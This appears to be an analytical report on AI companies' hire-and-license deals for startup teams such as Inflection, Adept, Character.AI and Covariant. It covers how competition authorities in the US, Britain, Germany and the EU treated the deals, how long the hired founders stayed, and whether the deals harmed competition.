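Competition authorities care more about whether the market lost a competitor when the hired people moved than about how long those people stay. No authority is known to have blocked or undone a hire-and-license deal. Britain, Germany and the European Commission concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger in substance, but only Britain went on to judge its effects, and it cleared the deal. US agencies have asked about several of the deals since 2024 but have not announced a finding on any.

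### Why the filing rules may not apply

The main US merger law, the Clayton Act of 1914, bars a company from acquiring another's shares or assets if this may substantially reduce competition. The original act covered only shares, and Congress added assets in 1950 to close the gap (Fridman, 2026, *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*). The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 required companies to report large deals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department in advance, and to wait up to 30 days before closing. The agencies now review most deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to Torys (2026).

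All four deals of 2024 were reportedly worth far more than the threshold. But Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) explains that a buyer must file only when it acquires voting shares, assets or a stake in an unincorporated business. Employees aren't assets that a startup can sell, and a non-exclusive license isn't usually considered a sale of assets because the startup keeps all the technology it had before.

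An exclusive license, by contrast, is close to a sale, because the owner gives up the right to let others use the technology. The agencies' 2017 guidelines apply merger analysis to exclusive licenses, and to licenses that are non-exclusive in name but exclusive in practice. If Amazon's contract restricted Covariant's sales to other companies, as the whistleblower alleged, the license may have counted as an acquisition.

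The agencies can also act against companies that structure a deal to avoid filing. In the clearest recent case, Toshiba sold all the voting shares in a subsidiary for $900 and, at the same time, sold Canon a single nonvoting share for $6 billion. The companies paid $5 million to settle the case in 2019, less than 0.1% of the price. Avoidance would be harder to prove in a hire-and-license deal, because the buyer can say it wanted only the team and needed it quickly, and both may be true.

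Fridman proposes treating know-how as an asset. When the agencies make merging companies sell part of their business to preserve competition, the orders often include know-how in what they must sell. A 2019 order defined business information to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees". If one company can sell such knowledge, Fridman argues, another can acquire it. A rule that covered only licenses would be easy to evade, since Microsoft could have moved most of its $620 million license fee into the waiver.

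The argument is reasonable, but it goes further than those orders do. They concern know-how that comes with a business, and Fridman acknowledges that none of them defines the employees themselves as assets. Goodwin considers it an open question whether targeted hiring and a non-exclusive license together amount to an acquisition of assets.

### Britain: the team was the business

The test in British merger law is whether two "enterprises" have stopped being distinct. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, regardless of which legal entity carries them on. Britain's Supreme Court has distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", which a buyer could get by buying equipment and hiring people separately. According to Weil, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had never applied this test to an acqui-hire of this kind before Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

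Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. Inflection still owned its chatbot, Pi, and its intellectual property, and could decide what to do with them. The people Microsoft had hired were working on Copilot, and Microsoft said it was not continuing Inflection's business, which offered products for both consumers and companies.

The CMA rejected this in its September 2024 decision. It reasoned that AI models and chatbots quickly become obsolete unless skilled people keep developing them, so the development team is the core of such a business. Almost all of Inflection's team had moved to Microsoft, bringing their shared know-how, and the CMA found that they were continuing at least their work on consumer AI there. It concluded that Microsoft had gained more than bare assets, because hiring people separately would not have given it a working team.

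Microsoft had also stressed that each employee chose whether to accept its offer. The CMA answered that the offers had depended on an agreement with Inflection and its shareholders to waive claims over the hiring. It also found that acquiring the team and its know-how would have been enough without the license, so a buyer can't avoid British review just by leaving the license out.

The CMA still had to show that the deal was large enough to review. Inflection's British revenue was too small, so the CMA used the alternative test, which requires that the two businesses together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service and that the deal increase that share. It counted visits to chatbot websites in Britain in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together received 60 to 70 percent of those visits, with Inflection contributing no more than 5 percentage points.

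Microsoft's share was so high because the CMA included ChatGPT, reasoning that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since first investing in 2019. In March 2025, the CMA decided in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) that the partnership itself did not qualify for a merger investigation. The two decisions can be consistent, since Microsoft could have had influence from the start without later gaining enough control to create a new merger.

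The CMA found that it could review the deal, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. Pi was about as capable as many other chatbots, but it had few users in Britain and had failed to increase or sustain their number. Rivals didn't see its emotional intelligence as a serious threat, and they could copy its features if consumers came to value them. Inflection's plan to sell models to businesses was at an early stage, and none of the potential customers who had looked at its models preferred them to those of established suppliers.

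A deal with a stronger startup, such as Windsurf, could therefore fail the same test.

### Germany and the European Commission: a merger they could not review

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took a similar view of the deal's substance. After examining Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders, it found that moving Inflection's workforce to Microsoft, together with the terms for using Inflection's main intellectual property, amounted to a de facto takeover (*Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany*, 2024).

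Germany can review a takeover of a company with little revenue if the buyer pays more than €400 million. Microsoft had paid more than that, but the law also requires the target to have substantial operations in Germany. The Bundeskartellamt decided that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users and closed the case. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said the authority could review such deals in future and prohibit them if necessary.

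A court ruling about a different company ended the European Commission's case on Microsoft's deal. The deal was below the revenue thresholds for EU review, and the companies had not notified any member state. But Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation allows member states to refer smaller deals to the Commission if they affect trade between EU countries and threaten competition. Seven states asked the Commission to examine the deal, and in July 2024 it considered that the conditions for a referral were met, according to IEU Monitoring (2024).

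The Commission had used the same article to review the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests with no European sales. On September 3, 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state cannot refer a deal it has no power to review under its own law, as Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) explains. The court also barred the Commission from encouraging such referrals, according to WebJosh's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says*.

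All seven states withdrew their requests, and on September 18 the Commission announced that it would take no decision. It still said the deal was a "concentration", the EU's legal term for a merger, because Microsoft had obtained everything needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, while Inflection had turned to another business. Its reasoning is useful guidance for future deals, but without a formal decision, nobody could challenge it in court.

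Some member states, however, including Italy, can call in deals below their usual thresholds, which gives them the power that the court said was missing. Italy called in Nvidia's purchase of the startup Run:ai and then referred it to the Commission. Nvidia challenged the referral in an EU court, which held a hearing in March 2026. In July, Goodwin expected a judgment later in the year. If the Commission wins, it may be able to review a future hire-and-license deal if even one country with this power refers it.

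### The American inquiries

The US agencies have more at stake, since all the companies in the 2024 deals are American. They have also published less.

| Deal | Inquiry | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | The FTC opened an investigation in 2024 | No published finding as of May 2026 |
| Amazon and Adept | The FTC asked Amazon for details in 2024 | None announced |
| Amazon and Covariant | The FTC confirmed that it was reviewing the whistleblower's complaint | None announced |
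| Google and Character.AI | The Justice Department was asking questions by May 2025 | None announced |

People cited in Sisco's *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (2025) said the Justice Department had told Google it was examining whether Google and Character.AI had structured their agreement to avoid merger review. PYMNTS's *DOJ Opens Antitrust Probe of Google's AI Partnership with Character.AI* (2025) adds that the inquiry was civil and at an early stage. Google told Reuters that it was always happy to answer regulators' questions.

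The agencies may have found problems despite their long silence. Goodwin suggests that they may think a case would be difficult under existing rules unless they can show deliberate avoidance. The Google deal would also be hard to undo now, since Noam Shazeer works for OpenAI and Character.AI is selling its business in bankruptcy. A fine for failing to file is still possible in principle, but it wouldn't restore a competitor.

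### New warnings, old rules

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has become steadily more critical of the deals. In January 2026 he said the agency was starting to look closely at acqui-hires and might issue guidance, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026). In March the FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). Ferguson told MLex (2026) that by June the agency had become better at finding the deals before they closed, and said their continued growth "fills me with some alarm".

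He also told companies that they no longer needed the structure because the agency would treat an ordinary merger fairly. He thought buyers had adopted it partly because the previous administration was hostile to acquisitions. But buyers kept using it after the administration changed in January 2025. Google made its deal with Windsurf, and Nvidia agreed to one with Poolside and to a $20 billion arrangement with the chip startup Groq. If that hostility had been the main reason for the structure, the deals should have become rarer. Buyers evidently value their speed even when regulators are friendlier.

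In March 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked for public comments on merger filings. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) warned of deals that leave a startup "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies were considering whether to extend the filing rules to acqui-hires and certain non-exclusive licenses. Comments closed on May 26, and it is unclear whether a proposed rule will follow.

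The filing form is the subject of a separate dispute. In February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down a longer version introduced the year before, ruling that the FTC had exceeded its authority and had not justified the extra work. The FTC has appealed and is accepting the old form again in the meantime. The form determines what companies must disclose once they have to file, so restoring the longer version would not by itself bring hire-and-license deals under review.

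But the case suggests that courts would be skeptical of a broader filing rule. In 2015, a federal appeals court did uphold an FTC rule that treated certain transfers of drug patent rights as acquisitions of assets. Fridman notes, however, that the court deferred to the agency's interpretation of the law under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

The European Commission published draft merger guidelines in April 2026, its first major revision in over 20 years. They include an "innovation shield", under which purchases of startups would generally raise no concerns if they meet certain conditions. The buyer must not be the largest company in the market or a "gatekeeper", a large platform subject to special EU rules. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are all gatekeepers, so the shield would not cover their purchases.

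The draft also discusses labor markets for the first time, including mergers that give an employer enough power to hold down wages, an obvious concern when the buyer mainly wants people. But the guidelines govern how the Commission judges deals it already has the power to review, so they don't solve the problem it had with Inflection. The Commission intended to publish a final version by the end of 2026, according to Financier Worldwide's *New era for merger control* (2026).

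Britain has made it easier to review such deals. Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to examine a takeover if the buyer has at least a third of a British market and £350 million in British revenue, and the target has some link to the country. Under this test, the deal no longer has to increase the buyer's market share.

### Did the deals harm competition?

Critics argue that the deals remove competitors without giving anyone a chance to object. In February 2026, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal said the deals appeared to be a tactic to evade antitrust scrutiny. NAAG, the state attorneys general's association, says more cautiously that a startup can stay legally independent while losing the people and technology that might have made it a serious competitor.

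Fridman adds that the payments are too large to be ordinary license fees. As of 2018, the highest upfront fee for a drug license was $240 million, well under half of what Microsoft paid Inflection. The comparison supports the view that the buyers were paying for more than technology. It doesn't show that competition suffered, a question Fridman leaves to the regulators.

Defenders reply that hiring people at higher pay is competition, and that the buyers can quickly put a team to work on products people will use. The American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* emphasizes how fast a company can hire skilled staff this way. Ferguson himself told MLex that the market for large language models was very competitive, and that buyers were more likely to want technology for their own products than to want to shut down a rival.

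Defenders also argue that the deals rescued startups that could no longer pay for training. *Shop Around* (Melamid, 2026) sets out the strict test that US merger law applies to such claims. The company must be likely to fail soon, have little hope of reorganizing in bankruptcy, and have made a good-faith search that found no other buyer.

Probably none of the startups would have passed the failing-firm test. Adept had talked to Meta and Microsoft, but only a full account of those talks would show whether Amazon was its last option. Neither Microsoft nor Inflection asked the CMA to assume that Inflection would have failed without the deal. Windsurf most clearly had another possible buyer, since Cognition was willing to buy even what remained after Google's deal.

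A weaker version of the rescue argument is more convincing. Adept and Character.AI could not keep training large models without much more money, so they might soon have stopped competing at the frontier anyway. Fridman overstates the case by writing that the buyers all targeted successful companies. Inflection had plenty of cash, but the CMA expected it to have great difficulty winning customers.

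Events since 2024 have weakened the claim that the buyers kept talent from moving to rivals. Shazeer went to OpenAI, and two of Adept's founders went to Meta. Pay at the top of the field has also been rising. In 2025 some researchers were negotiating packages of $250 million, according to a New York Times report that Fridman cites. That makes it harder to believe that a few employers are holding wages down, although pay at the top is little guide to what ordinary engineers earn. But most of the well-known people who left joined other large AI companies, so their freedom to move would have done little to help a new startup trying to hire them.

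The claim that competitors were lost has held up better. Adept, Inflection and Character.AI all stopped developing frontier models after their deals. No one can know how long each would have continued otherwise, but a company that loses its research leaders has little chance of recovering, even with new funding. Covariant kept most of its staff, so in its case the claim depends on whether its contract actually restricted sales.

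However, the market also gained competitors. Mustafa Suleyman's division at Microsoft now sells its own large models that compete with OpenAI's. In December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model from a research group that Covariant's Pieter Abbeel was leading in July. Customers may be better off with these models than with what three struggling startups could have built. But both companies were already very powerful in cloud computing, and people who wanted an AI supplier independent of the technology giants have fewer choices.

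If authorities had reviewed the deals before closing, they could have tested these arguments while other outcomes were still possible, for instance by checking whether another investor or buyer was available. A review would also have delayed the deals. The CMA's formal investigation of Inflection lasted seven weeks and began almost four months after Microsoft announced the hiring. A startup whose staff are already looking for other jobs might not survive a wait that long, though the initial US waiting period of 30 days would be easier to survive.

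## What the deals have in common and where they differ

The three companies that made the four deals of 2024 did so without waiting for a regulator and used much the same contract each time, but the results varied far more than the terms.

| | Microsoft and Inflection | Amazon and Adept | Google and Character.AI | Amazon and Covariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2024 |
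| Reported price | $650 million | $330 million | $2.7 billion | $380 million |
| People hired | Most of 70 | About 40 (an estimate) | About 30 | Three founders and others, about a quarter of the staff |
| Founders still at the buyer in December 2026 | Suleyman. Simonyan last confirmed in November 2025 | Four of five gone. Szot last confirmed in February 2026 | Shazeer gone. De Freitas unknown | Abbeel last confirmed in July 2026. Chen and Duan unknown |
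| Mandate | Consumer products, later frontier models | AI agents | Gemini, with Shazeer as one of three technical leaders | Warehouse robots. Abbeel later took over frontier models |
| Main output | The MAI models | Nova Act | A share in several Gemini models | Ergo, from Abbeel's group |
| Remaining company | Sells models to businesses, apparently on a small scale | About 20 people after the deal, present state unknown | Bankrupt, with a sale pending | Kept three quarters of its staff, present state unknown |

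Twelve founders moved to the buyers. At least five have left, all within two years, and four of those five came from Adept. Only Suleyman was clearly still with the buyer in December 2026, when *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (The News International, 2026) described him as chief executive of Microsoft AI. There is no recent information on whether the other six have stayed.

### What a year of work cost

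Outsiders don't know how many of the hires stayed, so the table below gives the cost per person-year for two cases. In one, nobody left. In the other, people left at a steady rate and half had gone after two years, roughly what the studies of acquired employees suggest for such teams. At that rate, the average hire works this many years out of a period of T years:

(2 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/2))

For Inflection, T is 2.7, which gives about 1.75 years per hire, or 123 person-years for 70 people. Dividing $650 million by 123 gives $5.3 million per person-year. The last column shows the whole fee divided by the time the best-known hire stayed.

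| Deal | Years counted | Cost per person-year if nobody left | Cost per person-year if half left within two years | Cost per year of the leader's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 2.7 | $650m ÷ 190 = $3.4m | $650m ÷ 123 = $5.3m | $240m (Suleyman) |
| Adept | 2.1 | $330m ÷ 83 = $4.0m | $330m ÷ 59 = $5.6m | $200m (Luan) |
| Character.AI | 2.3 | $2,700m ÷ 70 = $39m | $2,700m ÷ 48 = $56m | $1,400m (Shazeer) |
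| Covariant | 2.3 | Number of hires unknown | Number of hires unknown | $170m (Abbeel, if he is still there) |

The periods run to early December 2026, except Adept's, which ended when Amazon closed the lab. The figures exclude the hires' new pay.

The Adept figure is the least certain. GeekWire says that Amazon built the lab around "several dozen" Adept employees, which could mean 40 or 60. If Adept had the 100 employees that LinkedIn showed and two thirds of them moved, the cost with no departures falls to $2.4 million. If Amazon paid the $439 million that Adept and its investors reportedly received, the cost based on 40 people rises to $5.3 million. No plausible error in the price or headcount would bring the Character.AI figure near the others.

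The number of people Amazon hired from Covariant is unknown. If it was about 42, Amazon paid the same $4 million per person-year as for Adept, and Covariant would have had a staff of about 170.

The last column overstates what each buyer paid for its leader, because no buyer was paying for one person alone. But it is the only measure that covers all four deals, and three of them are surprisingly close on it. Google paid six to eight times as much per year of its leader's time as the other buyers did. The figures for Luan and Shazeer are final, but those for Suleyman and Abbeel will keep falling while they stay.

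### Did founders leave when their pay vested?

If vesting decided when founders left, departures should cluster around the dates when they gained ownership of large blocks of shares. The contracts are private, so only the timing of departures can be used to test this. Two of Adept's founders left after about a year, when many employees receive their first block, and Suleyman, whose shares vest over ten years, is still at Microsoft. Both facts are consistent with this explanation. Abbeel's terms are unknown, so his case can't be used to test it.

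Luan's departure is the main difficulty for the vesting explanation. He left after 20 months, which isn't an obvious vesting date and is well short of the usual three to four years. Bonifield (2026) reported in *Amazon’s AGI lab leader is leaving* that Luan wrote he was leaving "to cook up something new". His explanation is weak evidence, because a departing executive would be unlikely to say he had waited for his shares, but the date is stronger evidence. Shazeer's 22 months don't match an obvious vesting date either, and Adept's Erich Elsen left after only four months.

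The size of the deal may still have made it easier for Shazeer to leave, because his reported gains were for shares he already owned. According to *The Acqui-Hire Is No Longer a Distress Sale*, an essay by the venture capital firm Heavybit, most of the payment in older acqui-hires went to the founders through retention packages, which they had to stay to collect.

### The main model or a side lab

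Amazon's two deals offer the clearest comparison, because it hired Luan's and Abbeel's teams within ten weeks of each other at similar prices. The two men also started the AGI Lab together. Amazon's December 2024 announcement shows them together and describes the lab as "focused on long-term research bets". Luan headed the lab, and Abbeel was listed as an Amazon Scholar in robotics.

A year later, in a memo that Amazon published, Andy Jassy put Abbeel in charge of "the team that builds the base model". All of Amazon's other in-house AI products can draw on that model. The lab's work on agents was easier to do without, because AWS was already selling other tools for building and running agents and had started a $1 billion effort to place its engineers with businesses building them. When DeSantis wanted to concentrate people and computing power, the base model was the obvious project to keep.

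Luan's departure complicates the comparison, because he left before Amazon closed the lab, and a lab that has lost its founder is easier to close. He may have left because Abbeel had been given the more important job. Jassy promoted Abbeel about ten weeks before Luan announced his departure. Luan wrote that he could have taken on more areas at Amazon, which is evidence against this explanation, but he didn't say whether the base model was one of them.

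Shazeer's departure from Google is the strongest evidence against the idea that running the main model keeps a team together, because he helped lead Gemini, Google's most important AI project. Microsoft is a weaker counterexample. Its Inflection hires spent their first 19 months mostly on consumer products that ran on another company's models, and Microsoft kept the division even though Copilot did badly.

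Still, Google didn't close Gemini when Shazeer left. A central mandate seems to keep an employer from closing a team, but it doesn't stop the team's leader from taking a better offer.

### When the sponsor leaves

Rohit Prasad, who brought Luan into Amazon, left in December 2025, and Luan had left by the end of February. AI Engineer's *Agents, codebases, and teams* reports that Bryan Silverthorn, another of the Adept hires, led the lab after Luan. The lab closed in July, apparently because it had lost its protector, though it stayed open for seven months after Prasad left. DeSantis evidently either arrived without a plan to close it immediately or had other priorities.

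The same reshuffle advanced Abbeel's career at Amazon. Fortune (2025) describes him as a distinguished scientist in robotics at the time, so he worked outside Prasad's organization and had less to lose from Prasad's exit. A change in leadership can evidently help or hurt a hired founder, depending on what the new executive wants.

Google fits this explanation worst. Shazeer announced his move in June 2026, while Demis Hassabis was still running DeepMind and Sundar Pichai was still Google's chief executive. Hassabis stepped back only in August, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). At Microsoft, Satya Nadella recruited Suleyman and never left, but he also took Copilot away from him. Nadella's support may have kept Suleyman at the company even though Suleyman lost his original job.

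### A partner with better models

Amazon and Microsoft could both sell a partner's frontier models, so neither needed its hired team to succeed. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* puts Amazon's possible investments in Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $100 billion, about 300 times the reported price of the Adept deal. A company with that much invested elsewhere can close a lab and still offer its customers good models.

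At Microsoft, the partnership with OpenAI held the team back directly because the contract capped training. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" in an interview for *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

But Amazon had the same partner when it closed Luan's lab and when it gave Abbeel's group more resources, so access to Claude can't explain why the two teams fared so differently. Ergo is the strongest evidence against the idea that a buyer with a good partner neglects its own models.

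Microsoft's behavior after October 2025 supports the same conclusion. It kept its access to OpenAI's models and began to use Anthropic's too, yet it still gave Suleyman's division thousands of chips. Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed in mid-2025 that Microsoft pay Anthropic to improve Copilot, and said that "at the time, that was heresy," according to an account from The Information relayed by Parekh (2026) in the newsletter AI: Reset to Zero.

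One reason is cost. A buyer can resell a partner's model while it waits for its own, but it has to share the revenue and the bill grows with use, which gives it more and more reason to switch. In July 2026 Microsoft was moving some features in its apps from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own, according to Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*. By November it was openly competing with OpenAI, and Microsoft AI claimed that its security model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one test at less than 2 percent of the cost per task.

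Google had its own leading models, so it had the least need of a partner. It gave Shazeer a central role and a lot of computing power, which fits this explanation, but it still lost him.

### Outside offers and luck

Shazeer's departure looks less unusual alongside other departures from Google DeepMind. Fortune (2026), citing data from the firm Zeki, reports that in the second quarter of 2023 the lab hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 that ratio had fallen to 2. In 2025 it was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Of those who left DeepMind in the latest 12 months, 14 percent went to OpenAI and 25 percent to Anthropic. Most of the people leaving DeepMind had presumably never been part of an acqui-hire.

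According to Axios, leading researchers choosing an employer weigh the money, access to computing power, the company's chances of leading the field and whether they trust its leaders. A buyer can match a rival's pay and computing power, but it can't do much about the other two if the rival is ahead.

Chance can also explain a lot when there are so few cases. Given the exit rates in the retention studies, losing two of the four best-known hires within two years was an ordinary result, so an observer may be inventing reasons for something close to a coin toss.

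The Adept founders fit this less well. If each of the five had a 37 percent chance of leaving within two years, the chance that at least four would leave is about 7 percent. At 50 percent each, it is 19 percent. But these figures assume that people decide independently, and founders who have worked together for years often don't. Two of the four went to the same company, Meta. One departure may have made the next more likely, which would make four departures much less surprising.

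Outside offers also can't explain the lab's closure, since Amazon chose to close it while many of the Adept hires were apparently still there. For the most sought-after hires, the offers they receive probably affect whether they stay more than anything the buyer does. What the buyer does with the people who remain seems to depend mostly on the team's place in its plans. The evidence for the claim about buyers comes mainly from how one company treated two teams, so it could easily be wrong.

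### What commentators made of the deals

The harshest verdict on the deals comes from Siegler, a former technology investor who had followed them since 2024. In June 2026, just after Shazeer's announcement, his *About Those "Hackquisitions"* concluded that the first deals had not worked out as the buyers hoped. He could not see what Microsoft had got for its $650 million or how useful Nova Act was to Amazon. He suggested this may be because such deals don't align incentives well. The buyer pays the startup's shareholders before the team has done any work, and the people with the most say in the deal are often those who can most easily leave.

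That is a good argument, and Shazeer's case supports it. Siegler's facts are less reliable. He writes that Shazeer left less than a year after the deal, but it was almost two years. He also thought the Covariant team was "pretty much gone" from Amazon, but a month later Amazon confirmed that Abbeel was leading its frontier research.

In late July, Wilkins (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Amazon alone in *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure*. Both articles predate Microsoft's second base model and Ergo. After those releases, "no-shows", one of Siegler's words for the deals at their worst, is a poor description of two of the four. The releases don't refute the critics, though, since neither put its maker clearly ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic.

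Investors tend to judge the deals less harshly. Heavybit argues that an acqui-hire no longer means that a startup has failed. It classes the Adept and Inflection deals as normal acqui-hires, though the numbers in Inflection's were unusually big. *Bitter Lessons From HALO'd Companies*, an essay by the investor Michael Dempsey, relays the view that the deals are an admission that talent is now worth more than products. On that view, a buyer that closes a product or lets licensed technology become outdated has not necessarily wasted its money.

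The best argument for the deals is that the buyers keep making them. Unlike outsiders, the buyers know who stayed, what the license was worth and how much the team contributed. Google lost Shazeer in June 2026, yet in August it was in talks with Mechanize about another hire-and-license deal, which suggests it did not regard the Character.AI deal as a mistake in principle. This isn't proof, because companies repeat mistakes, and one that fears losing a team to a rival may knowingly overpay.

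Academic researchers have been more cautious than either camp. Most of their work on these deals concerns the law, and no published study yet compares the hired teams' output with that of similar people hired in the ordinary way.

Four deals are also a small and unusual sample. *The Reverse Acqui-Hire Era*, a newsletter article, counts at least six major deals with the same structure between March 2024 and July 2025. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, using PitchBook data, counts about four thousand AI teams that larger companies absorbed over five years in deals of every kind. Deals with no public price rose from 398 in 2020 to 1,271 in 2025. The four are well known because their founders were famous and the prices were very high, and famous founders get the most offers. A typical ten-person engineering team acquired with little publicity might have stayed much longer, or achieved less.

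### What ordinary hiring could have brought

The simplest alternative to these deals was to hire researchers one at a time, with no license fee. The license fee per person who moved was about $9 million for Inflection, $8 million for Adept and $90 million for Character.AI. Ordinary hiring would have been cheaper if the buyer could have attracted equally good people with signing bonuses below those amounts.

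That seems likely for most of the engineers, but it is less clear for the leaders. By 2025 a few researchers were negotiating packages of as much as $250 million, so the Inflection price looks modest for a deal that included Suleyman and Simonyan.

Microsoft also used ordinary hiring. In 2025 it recruited Amar Subramanya, who had spent 16 years at Google, and he brought more than 20 AI specialists from DeepMind with him, according to The Kashmir Monitor's *Microsoft Hires Top Google AI Exec, Calls First Week ‘Energizing’*. So a company can move a sizable group without a license. But Subramanya left for Apple after about four months, according to Neowin's *Four months after Google exit, Microsoft AI CVP Amar Subramanya defects*. He stayed for less time than Luan or Shazeer, though hiring him cost far less. It is unclear how many of the specialists remained.

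Microsoft's later recruits are not a simple substitute for the Inflection team, because Microsoft might have found it harder to recruit them without the Inflection deal. Subramanya and many of his colleagues came from DeepMind, which Suleyman had co-founded, and they joined a division he was already running. Axios points out that one or two important hires can attract others. By November 2025 the superintelligence team also included people from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is impossible to say how many of them would have joined a company without a well-known research leader.

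Hiring Abbeel the ordinary way looks like a better choice for Amazon only in hindsight. He turned out to be the hire who mattered most, and Amazon could surely have paid him a very large salary for much less than $380 million. But in August 2024 it wanted a team and a license for its warehouses, and it had no obvious reason to recruit a robotics professor to lead its work on language models.

### What the startups would have become

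The startups in these deals were training expensive models without enough revenue to pay for them. Dempsey makes much the same point when he treats Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Windsurf as examples of how hard it was to build an AI company in those years. The day Google hired Character.AI's founders, Fortune (2024) suggested that the AI startup era was beginning to implode, which was closer to the truth for these companies but wrong as a general forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown large enough to prepare for public listings, and buyers were still paying billions for startup teams in 2026.

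Character.AI had the clearest problem, a computing bill that exceeded its revenue by at least $8.5 million a month in 2024. The death that led to the first lawsuit happened before the deal, so the company would have faced that suit even if its founders had stayed. With Shazeer, it would have had a better chance of raising money and cutting its costs. But without the deal it might also have failed sooner, because it depended on Google's payment to keep operating.

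A few days after the deal, about 100 employees at a retreat in Napa closely questioned the interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, about the company's future, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025).

Siegler noted in 2024 that each startup presented its deal as a change of direction: Inflection would serve businesses, Adept would concentrate on agents, and Character.AI would stop relying on its own models. All three plans were sensible and cheaper than training frontier models. The founders could have carried them out themselves, with their research teams intact, instead of making deals. But they would have been running smaller companies with more modest aims, and several of them plainly wanted to do frontier research.

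A startup that refused a deal could also lose people. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg tried to make this kind of deal with Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever turned him down, and Meta then hired the startup's chief executive, Daniel Gross.
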